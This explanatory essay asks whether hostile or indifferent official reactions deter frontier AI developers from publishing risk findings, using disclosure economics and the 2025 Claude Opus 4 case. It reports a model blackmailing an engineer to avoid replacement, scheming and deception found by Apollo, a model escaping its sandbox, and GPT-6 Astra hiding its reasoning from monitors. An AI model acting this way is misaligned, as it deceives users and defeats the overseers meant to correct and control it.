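# Whether hostile or indifferent official reactions discourage frontier AI developers from disclosing risks

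## What frontier developers disclose and how officials can react

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They test a model before releasing it and usually publish much of what they find, including unfavorable results, such as evidence that the model could help someone build a weapon or that it sometimes deceives users. Officials have responded to such findings with technical interest, indifference and open suspicion. Some people worry that indifference and suspicion lead developers to publish less. Judging whether this happens requires knowing what developers publish, what they are obliged to publish, and how governments can respond.

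### System cards

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report that a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a proposal for legislation, recommends that the card summarise how the developer tested the model, what the results were and what precautions they made necessary. The developer would publish the card when it releases the model and update it after any substantial revision. It could leave out details that could endanger the public or the model's security.

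These documents have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers seven areas:

- the tests that the company's own policy on catastrophic risks requires
- hacking ability
- the handling of harmful requests
- safety when the model operates a computer by itself
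- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend
- the welfare of the model
- general capabilities

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and engaged outside evaluators for others, among them the research non-profit METR.

Officials argue about two kinds of result in such a card. Dangerous-capability findings show that a model could help cause serious harm. In the September 2026 card, for example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Misalignment findings show a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions. The same card includes one about honesty. Testers gave Mythos 5.1 standing instructions, like those from businesses that build on a model, to assert things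 it had the information to recognise as false. When the falsehood seemed fairly harmless, it complied more often than recent Claude models had.

The difference matters when someone questions the developer's motives. A cynic can read a warning about a dangerous capability as an advertisement for a powerful product. It is harder to see what a company gains commercially from announcing that its model lies more readily than the last one. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has published unflattering results of this kind. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a summary released alongside a longer system card, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was better at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, and it sometimes managed to evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to.

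Omissions from a card are much harder to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observed that published information rarely lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Outside assessors do not fully solve the problem, because a developer that gives them confidential access can also influence when they assess, what they look at and what they publish. A count of cards or pages can reveal a missing card but not a missing paragraph, so it is a rough measure of disclosure.

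### Public and private channels

Public disclosure means publishing a finding, while private notification means telling a government or an outside evaluator about it without publishing. A developer can use both for the same events, and the two accounts can differ in detail. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form. The next day it published a report on several such incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the report did not go into detail about the other government agencies involved.

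Private disclosure lets a government act on details that would help attackers if published, while publication brings in people no official would have thought to consult. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues for publication because outside experts can find mistakes in a company's testing and society can prepare defences only against capabilities it has heard of. If a developer stopped publishing its findings but kept describing them to officials, the state might lose nothing while researchers and the public lost a great deal. Any claim that disclosure has fallen therefore has to specify whether it means disclosure to officials or to the public.

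A second distinction is between test results, which describe what a model did in a situation set up to test it, and incident reports, which describe harm or unintended behaviour that has already happened. The two can overlap. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic reported this in the system card as a low-severity incident, although it happened during a test. Incidents also affect risk assessments. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

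Developers have more freedom to withhold test results than incidents, because outsiders are less likely to know about them. If a company finds in its own laboratory that a model can help with a weapon and keeps quiet, probably nobody outside will ever hear of it. An incident may leave traces on other people's computers, and the owners may report it first. If hostile or indifferent official reactions discourage disclosure, the effect is probably largest for test results, where it would also be hardest to detect.

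### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

For most of 2025, developers in the United States that published system cards did so voluntarily. Anthropic acknowledged this in July and argued for a law so that companies could not later withdraw such disclosures. At the time, there were two sets of promises but no law requiring disclosure.

The first came from the White House, which announced commitments by seven companies on 21 July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* described the commitments as an immediate way of addressing risks ahead of a longer-term effort. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant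 new model they released to the public, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and governments. The promises were to hold until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

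The commitments' wording gave companies latitude in several places. Companies had to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judged that for itself. Under the July text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces, promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. A company slightly behind its rivals could therefore have released model after model without having to report on any of them. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at the company's own most advanced model instead, which still excluded smaller or cheaper releases. Neither text set a deadline, and Transformer recorded the argument that the commitments never required a report on the day of release. A developer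 could publish late, or not at all, and still plausibly argue that it had kept its commitments.

The second set dates from the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced on 21 May that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework. Unlike a system card, this document sets out in advance what level of severe risk the company would regard as intolerable and what it would do if a model came near that level. The companies promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

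The Seoul text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), is more explicit than its predecessor about public and private disclosure. The companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still give trusted actors, including their home governments, the information they cannot publish.

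Neither set of commitments included a penalty. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. California and the European Union have since made part of this disclosure compulsory. Where it remains voluntary, how much reaches the public depends on the developer's willingness to disclose, which officials could plausibly affect.

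### Five official reactions

An official reaction is whatever a government or its officials say or do after a disclosure. Five kinds recur.

- Accusation: an official attacks the developer's motives, for instance by calling the finding fear-mongering or a bid for favourable regulation.
- Silence: officials neither answer the finding nor visibly act on it.
- Technical scrutiny: government experts examine the finding, repeat the test or run tests of their own.
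- Sanction: the government imposes a cost on the developer, such as a lost contract or a restriction on its sales.
- Reporting requirement: the government tells developers that they must disclose findings or incidents of a given type.

Britain offers an example of technical scrutiny. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes a public overview of two years of government-led testing of leading models in areas including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. An official body that runs such tests has its own evidence for judging whether a developer's warning is sound.

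Governments can combine these reactions, and officials in the same government may react differently to the same finding. Accusation and sanction are hostile and silence is indifferent, but these labels describe officials' conduct, not their reasons. A ministry may cancel a contract over price in the same month that the contractor publishes something alarming, and officials who appear silent may be reading closely and asking questions in private. If companies publish more after a reporting requirement takes effect, they may simply be complying, so the increase is weak evidence of whether they feel safe volunteering anything further.

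### US policy from 2025 to 2026

By autumn 2026 the American government was asking AI developers for far more information than it had in early 2025, mostly without a law requiring them to provide it. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had directed developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. As late as May 2026, CIO Dive reported, Trump dropped an order on voluntary government review of new models on the day he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. He signed one on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers could choose to give the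 government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* called this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, although the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The government went further ten days later, a date given in the software vendor Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, with an export-control directive that led to the suspension of two Claude models. In September the heads of AI companies signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, declared that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional", but, as Curi and colleagues pointed out, they did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed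 to do so. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting the next week, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, though one of its vice chairs was to build a reporting system for the companies.

### The causal question

A chilling effect is a reduction in speech or reporting caused by fear of the consequences. Here, the question is whether developers would have disclosed more if officials had reacted differently. Disclosing more can mean reporting more findings, publishing earlier, giving fuller detail, or publishing something the developer told only to a government. The answer may also depend on how the officials' reaction would have differed. A developer might disclose more if officials responded with technical scrutiny instead of an accusation, but not if they responded with silence.

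A hostile or indifferent official reaction has a chilling effect if a company then discloses less than it would have under a friendlier government, but nobody can observe what it would have disclosed. The record shows only that a company disclosed something, officials reacted, and the company's later disclosures were longer or shorter, or came earlier or later. A company that publishes less after an accusation may have been in a hurry to release its next model, or may have decided that the details would help attackers. An increase in disclosure is just as ambiguous, because more capable models generate more findings and new laws require more documentation. Disclosure can therefore grow every year and still fall short of what a friendlier government would have received. Estimating the effect requires a comparison, such as a rival that officials left alone, or an industry in which the law began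 to protect people who report their own mistakes.

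## How official reactions could change what a developer publishes

Since about 1980, economists have studied why companies volunteer unfavourable information about themselves. Their earliest answer implies that officials hardly need to encourage disclosure, because customers and investors will punish companies that stay silent. Later work explains why companies often stay silent anyway, and helps show where an official reaction could matter.

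### When silence counts as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the basic result that a seller who knows how good a product is, and can prove it, will disclose this to a buyer who sees only whether the seller has offered proof. As Verrecchia (2001) explains in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, a rational buyer assumes that withheld information is unfavourable and marks the product down until the seller does better by revealing the truth. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows a lower lifetime cost for one model, which would lead a careful customer to wonder about the charts he left at the office.

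Suppose every developer has tested its model for safety, and the results are spread evenly from 0 (very alarming) to 1 (entirely reassuring). If nobody publishes, outsiders rate each developer at the average, 0.5, so every developer with a result above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too. This continues until only the developers with the very worst results have nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a developer could not hide a bad result by staying silent.

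Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a modest cost of disclosure stops the process early. Suppose publishing costs every developer the same amount, c, measured on the same scale as its result, q. A developer that publishes ends up with q − c. If it stays silent, and outsiders believe that everyone below some threshold t does the same, they rate it at that group's average, t/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With c = 0.1, the bottom 20% stay silent. With c = 0.3, 60% do, and at 0.5 nobody publishes. The threshold is twice the cost because developers with middling results join the silent group and raise its average, which makes silence more attractive to the rest. As Zhu (2015) observes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides on the 1983 paper, outsiders can then no longer tell whether a silent company has bad news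 or news too ordinary to be worth the cost.

A temporary cost delays publication. Zhu points out that companies may publish late because the cost of publishing has fallen in the meantime. If the publishing cost c drops from 0.3 to 0.1 over a few months, developers with results between 0.2 and 0.6 will publish at the end of that period rather than the beginning. Zhu also gives a rival explanation, that managers withhold bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it.

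Unravelling also fails when outsiders do not know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without altering the company's future earnings. Part of the answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has the information. Suppose that publishing costs nothing, that test results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that outsiders see a 75% chance that a developer ran a certain test. Developers that ran it then stay silent if the result is below one third. Half of the silent developers never ran the test and would average 0.5. The other half ran it and average one sixth. Outsiders therefore rate the whole group at one third, which is what a developer at the threshold would get by publishing. If outsiders were 96%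 sure of the test, the threshold would fall to one sixth. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the point to witnesses, whose listeners may doubt how much the witnesses know.

This second failure seems more serious for frontier AI, because readers of a system card can rarely tell which tests the developer ran but did not report.

Verrecchia's c is the same whatever the result, but officials do not accuse a developer of fear-mongering for reporting that its model is safe. Suppose that results below 0.4 count as alarming, and that publishing one brings a penalty of 0.3 in hostility while publishing a better result brings none. Every developer with a result above 0.4 publishes. No developer below 0.4 does, because even the best of them would end up with about 0.1 after the accusation, against 0.2 for staying silent. A general penalty of 0.3 would silence 60% of developers rather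 than 40%, but in both cases the public sees no alarming results. Under the targeted penalty most developers still publish, so disclosure looks healthier than it is.

Developers can also avoid having anything to disclose by not running a test. In the example with a general cost of 0.1, 80% of developers publish and incur it, so the average developer ends up with 0.42. A developer that could convince everyone in advance that it would never run the test would keep 0.5. Verrecchia reports a common finding that companies often do better by committing to silence before the information arrives, or by never acquiring it. Developers will still run the many tests they need for their own engineering, but tests that mainly produce uncomfortable findings for a system card are easier to give up.

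### Weighing a single finding

The models above describe a whole population of companies, but a simpler calculation describes one developer deciding whether to publish one finding. Let r be the harm the developer expects from official hostility; b the credit it would get from customers and staff for publishing; g the value of a useful official response, such as help fixing the problem; and p the harm it would suffer if others noticed it was withholding something. The developer publishes if r is less than b + g + p.

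| Situation | b | g | p | b + g + p | r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some officials are hostile, others help | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Publish |
| Nobody in government helps | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Withhold |
| Nobody helps, but withholding is costlier | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | Publish |

Hostility is the same in all three rows. Silence from the agencies that could have used the finding changes the decision in the second row, and pressure from people who need not be officials reverses it in the third. Indifference without hostility would be much less of a problem. If r fell to zero along with g, the developer would clearly choose to publish, unless publication had some other serious drawback.

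Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers only illustrate how they interact. Hostility changes the decision only when the benefits and costs of publishing a finding are close. If the benefits came to 12, the developer would still publish after r rose from 2 to 7. Because r is an expected cost, a one-in-ten chance of losing a contract worth 50 counts as 5. A single sanction could therefore raise r for every developer that hears of it and comes to think such a loss more likely.

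Private notification gives the developer a third choice. This example assumes that officials respond as usefully to a private report as to a public one and do not attack its sender, and that the public still holds the lack of publication against the company. With the numbers in the first row, publishing yields b + g − r = 0, silence yields −1, and telling officials privately yields g − p = 1. A developer that would otherwise have published therefore reports privately. Officials who denounce public warnings but listen to private ones would encourage this shift, and could sincerely say that developers were still reporting risks to them.

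### Hostility as a tax on candour

A developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results gives officials something to attack, while a competitor that never ran the tests does not, even if its model is more dangerous. Hostile officials may therefore penalise developers for openness rather than for dangerous models. Developers already have commercial reasons to disclose little. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that economic incentives may keep companies from thoroughly researching or publicising findings that could hurt a product's adoption or its treatment by regulators. Officials control regulatory treatment directly and, as large customers, influence adoption.

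Some people who want outsiders to criticise system cards more severely have seen the same danger in their own proposal. They argue that a company should not face more hostility for a poor card than for no card, because that would hurt the more open companies and give all of them a reason to publish less. They suggest that critics also question competitors that have stayed silent. If a company admits to a mistake in training, a critic can object to the mistake and, in the same statement, ask the company's competitor whether it made it too. This raises p for the competitor as well as r for the company that disclosed the mistake. Officials could do the same, though it takes more effort than making an accusation.

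A developer might not disclose more to a government that took its warnings seriously. Commenters on *What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a list of safety measures, disagreed about what companies fear from transparency. Orpheus16 thought one of their main fears was that a government that understood the dangers might regulate the industry. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this was the main one. He mentioned damage to a company's public image and the possibility that a better-informed government would merge the companies into a national programme to advance AI faster. On either view, an attentive official can be as unwelcome to a developer as a hostile one, and a response that is useful to the public may leave the developer worse off.

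Accusations may not hurt the developer. Customers may take an official's irritation as a sign that the product is powerful, and staff may unite behind the company. If so, r is small or even negative, and the argument applies only to reactions with material consequences, such as lost contracts.

### Rivals and release dates

Many developers probably worry more about competitors than about officials. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that many AI companies are start-ups running at enormous losses, and that falling behind competitors is likely the most salient threat to their survival. Testing and writing up the results take weeks of skilled work just when the company wants to release. If these pressures alone outweighed the 6 that publication was worth in the first row of the table, the developer would withhold the finding however friendly the government was.

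A warning can also help a competitor directly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing lets defenders protect themselves, but it also gives a rival some evidence that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. In the paper's numerical illustration, a laboratory gains 4 by warning, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When that happens, the laboratory loses 3 if it has an advanced lead to protect and 1 if it does not. An advanced laboratory therefore reports only if the burden of preparing the warning is below about 2.2, which is 4 minus 61% of 3, and a less advanced one reports if it is below about 3.4. If that burden is spread evenly between 0 and 12, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a hazard report it, and 28% of the others do. The laboratories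 with the most capable models are the most likely to stay silent, even without any hostility from officials.

Officials still have some influence in this model because the gain from warning depends partly on whether anyone acts on it, so a government that ignores warnings lowers the gain. When Ding uses an outside reward to raise the gain from 4 to 7, reporting rises to 33% and 50%. However, the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident ends up slightly higher than if nobody could warn. A confidential channel to defenders works better. With the gain at 4, adding one alongside public warnings raises total reporting to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. These figures depend on values that Ding chose for illustration, but they show that companies can disclose more in total while moving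 towards private notification.

Economic theory does not settle whether competition generally reduces disclosure. According to Verrecchia, models in which a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market tend to predict that competition encourages disclosure, while models of companies already in the market tend to predict the opposite. In one model of existing companies, each publishes roughly what its rival already expected and withholds dramatic news, good or bad. An AI developer that did the same could publish a long, accurate system card containing almost nothing surprising.

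Competition and official hostility can both discourage a developer from disclosing risks, and their effects add up. If delay and the risk of helping a rival already nearly outweigh the benefits of publishing, an official's anger is more likely to prevent it. Fierce competition could therefore make disclosure more sensitive to officials' reactions. Hostility would be irrelevant only if competition had already stopped the developer from publishing, or if the benefits of publishing were large enough to outweigh both deterrents.

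### What candour earns

A bank choosing an AI supplier has reason to prefer one that documents its product's faults. Researchers who care about safety may prefer to work for a company that publishes their results, and they are scarce enough to influence developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's list, Orpheus16 commented that a reputation for secrecy can harm a developer. If the benefits of openness are large, b and p together exceed any plausible r, and developers will keep publishing even if officials criticize them. An unfair accusation might even increase the credit they receive for disclosing.

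But people can hold an omission against a company only if they notice it. The same Californian report found that the industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency and remained systematically opaque in key areas. A company faces no embarrassment for leaving out something that most others also leave out. Reputation also attaches to a company as a whole, while the decision to withhold concerns a single finding. Stein-Perlman, who wants companies to be more open, wrote that the more responsible a company seems, the more sympathetic one should be when it says that being more transparent on its own would not be worthwhile. That is reasonable, but it lets a company earn trust with early disclosures and then rely on that trust to make fewer later.

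### Criticism of exaggerated warnings

The argument so far assumes that developers' findings are sound. Officials who complain of fear-mongering dispute this, and they have a respectable theoretical case. In most of the models in Verrecchia's survey, companies must tell the truth if they say anything. When nobody can check a claim and lying carries no penalty, which economists call cheap talk, a message can still be partly informative, but only if the two sides' interests are close enough. A developer that gains attention or favourable rules from frightening people has interests rather far from the public's. Official scepticism makes exaggeration less rewarding. If it leads developers to drop their weakest warnings, they publish fewer alarming findings and the public is better informed.

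The effect of official criticism depends on whether the critic can tell a sound warning from an inflated one. Suppose publishing either kind benefits the developer by 6 units. An agency that repeats the test before commenting might reduce that benefit by 1 for a sound finding, because the developer spends time answering questions, and by 8 for an inflated one, because the developer is embarrassed. The developer would then publish only the sound finding. If an official instead denounced every warning, reducing the benefit by 7 each time, the developer would publish neither. Criticism therefore improves the published record if officials examine the findings first, but otherwise only shortens it. Critics of Anthropic's 2026 announcement of its Mythos model charged that its warnings were marketing. Evidence about the particular findings can support or undermine such a charge.

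### Signs of a chilling effect

If official reactions do reduce disclosure, the reduction could take several forms, some much easier to see than others.

- Less testing: a developer stops running tests that tend to produce alarming results, or stops inviting outside evaluators to run them. The only public trace may be a test that appears in one system card and is missing from the next. Developers also retire tests that have become too easy for their models.
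- Less publishing: cards arrive later, cover fewer models or omit whole categories of finding. Fear of what plaintiffs might do with a finding in court could have the same effect.
- Softer wording: a result moves from the summary to an appendix, or "the model deceived testers" becomes "the model showed some inconsistency". Detecting this requires someone to read successive cards side by side. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, did so for transparency and verifiability, comparing the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.
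- A move to private notification: officials or evaluators turn out to know of findings that the developer never published. Security can hardly justify this for a finding that a model flatters its users.
- Rivals learning from the example: developers that nobody has criticised become more guarded after seeing what happened to one that spoke up.

Which findings a developer leaves out of a card can help show why it left them out. A developer in a hurry would probably cut fairly evenly, including from the parts that flatter the product. One concerned about attackers would probably remove details of dangerous capabilities but leave misalignment findings mostly intact. One that feared accusation would probably remove whatever officials have found most irritating and keep the reassuring results.

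If officials attack one developer and its rivals respond by becoming just as cautious, the difference between them will be small even when the chilling effect is large. It is therefore better to compare each developer with its own earlier practice as well, and to look for evidence of what its staff believed would happen if they published.

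## Claude Opus 4 and the accusation of fear-mongering, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. In October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of fear-mongering. The dates and the texts suggest that his accusation was not a punishment for publishing the blackmail finding.

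### The blackmail test

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages long. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that it was nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's previous model. Thirty of the pages were an alignment assessment, the first Anthropic had included in a card.

For the blackmail test, Anthropic told Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also gave the model a standing instruction to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the replacement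 as more capable but sharing its values, and more often when the replacement seemed to have different values. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic said in the same passage that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Opus 4 had other ways to try to avoid replacement, such as emailing pleas to people who could change the decision, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic described extreme actions like blackmail as rare and difficult to elicit in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models, and concluded that the findings did not amount to a major new risk.

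The blackmail result drew most of the attention, but another finding was arguably worse for the company. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice and attributed most of the behaviour to the model's excessive readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it had since largely corrected. It also acknowledged that it had no Apollo test results for the final model.

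Anthropic also released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls the AI Safety Level 3 Standard. It adopted them as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had become capable enough to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards concentrated on biological risk and on protecting the model from theft. The blackmail test did not prompt them, although news coverage tended to conflate the two. Anthropic considered the misalignment finding in the card tolerable.

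### Public anger and federal silence

The first hostile reaction came from the public. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) described a backlash on social media, much of it about a different test, in which the model reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Some people pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and the company, which counts against the theory that such findings are advertising. Before the launch, an Anthropic product manager had told Goldman that the company wanted to press other laboratories to improve safety, in what it calls a "race to the top".

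Goldman thought the episode would probably make other companies less forthcoming. That would be difficult to establish because, as her article shows, OpenAI and Google had already published model cards late or not at all that spring, before the blackmail test became public.

The federal government made little visible response. Its general attitude was already clear. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President Vance suggested in his Paris speech that February that AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors. Administration officials were annoyed with Anthropic in the spring of 2025 over its opposition to a ban on state AI laws, its hiring of former Biden staff and the forecasts of job losses by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. They mostly kept any views they had on the blackmail test to themselves. Their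 public silence does not prove indifference, since Anthropic mentioned in the card that it was working with government partners to check its security measures. Still, a developer had little reason to think that a misalignment finding would lead the American government to do anything.

### Criticism from the UK AI Security Institute

In July, twelve researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute published a more detailed response, a critique of research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, and the field collapsed when one of them reviewed his videotapes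 and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal.

They criticised a larger version of the blackmail experiment that Anthropic published in June, not the one in the system card. Nolan (2025) reported the larger experiment's main result in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The two scenarios are similar enough for most of the criticism to apply to both.

One objection is that a contrived scenario reveals little about how often a model would behave this way elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues noted that Anthropic had conceded in its supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also objected that many such studies lack a control condition. A model told both to finish a task and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and researchers may report that it resists being shut down.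 A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell scheming from an ordinary attempt to follow conflicting instructions.

Some of this criticism does not apply to the May card. Anthropic gave a frequency instead of an anecdote, compared the model with its predecessors, varied the values of the replacement and stated that the model had no other way to survive. But Anthropic had also told the model to think about its own goals, so the model may have been playing the part its instructions suggested. The 84% figure therefore measures behaviour in one artificial situation. It does show that Anthropic's training had not removed the behaviour, which is useful for the public to know about a product that businesses connect to their email.

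The paper is close to ideal technical scrutiny. It did not accuse anyone of seeking advantage. It argued that concerned researchers might over-interpret results that confirmed their fears, and it praised an earlier Anthropic study for its well-chosen control. A developer that took its advice would publish more about each finding, including how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. The developer might also publish later and drop its weakest results, because the paper argued that the field favoured speed too much over rigour.

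### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. He wrote that an AI system was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was deeply afraid, and called on the public to force companies to share data about what worried people, including misalignment.

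Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and holding it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In Sacks's version, a large company frightens the public into supporting rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and could make the country lose its race with China.

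The warnings need not be false, since a company can sincerely believe that its product is dangerous and still profit from the rules that follow. People outside the administration were suspicious too. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, which is scathing about Sacks, conceded that many of the industry's critics also regard such warnings as self-serving, because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful. It found the argument less persuasive from Sacks and his ally Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, since they had influenced AI policy by working directly for the president.

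Sacks's post quoted Clark's essay, which Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, thought had intensified a frustration that had been building for months. A few days later Sacks wrote that "the real issue is not research" but Anthropic's agenda of bringing in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the White House supported. After the moratorium failed, it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the fight as one over state regulation as much as federal.

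The charge was therefore a reaction to advocacy, and it came five months after the blackmail finding. A company that published the same system card but stayed out of California politics could have escaped most of it. But the advocacy and the findings were not fully separate. Clark wrote that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning behaviour that suggests the model recognises what it is and when someone is testing it. He concluded, in his metaphor, that the pile of clothes on the chair was beginning to move. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against this sort of language in July. The law Clark wanted would also have compelled companies to publish more findings, so an official who attacks the campaign for it is at least indirectly resisting disclosure.

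Sacks eventually criticised the blackmail research itself. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quotes him as claiming that the study's creators revised the prompt more than 200 times to get the behaviour they wanted. The complaint resembles the British one, but Summerfield and colleagues used it to ask for better experiments, and Anthropic had itself disclosed that the behaviour was hard to elicit. An official who had at first dismissed research as beside the point was now disputing a published finding, which is closer to what people worried about a chilling effect have in mind.

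### The replies from Anthropic and Reid Hoffman

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, stressed that the company agreed with the administration in many areas. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was more combative. He named Anthropic, along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, among the companies trying to deploy AI safely, and called it one of the good guys. Hoffman was not neutral, since his venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic and he was a major donor to the Democrats. Sacks responded by calling him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk agreed. The exchange probably made it harder for anyone to discuss Anthropic's warnings on their merits.

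Amodei replied on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He praised Vance's recent remarks on AI and listed the company's work for the government, including a two-year agreement with the Department of War worth $200 million. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress. On start-ups, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early form of the exemption, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

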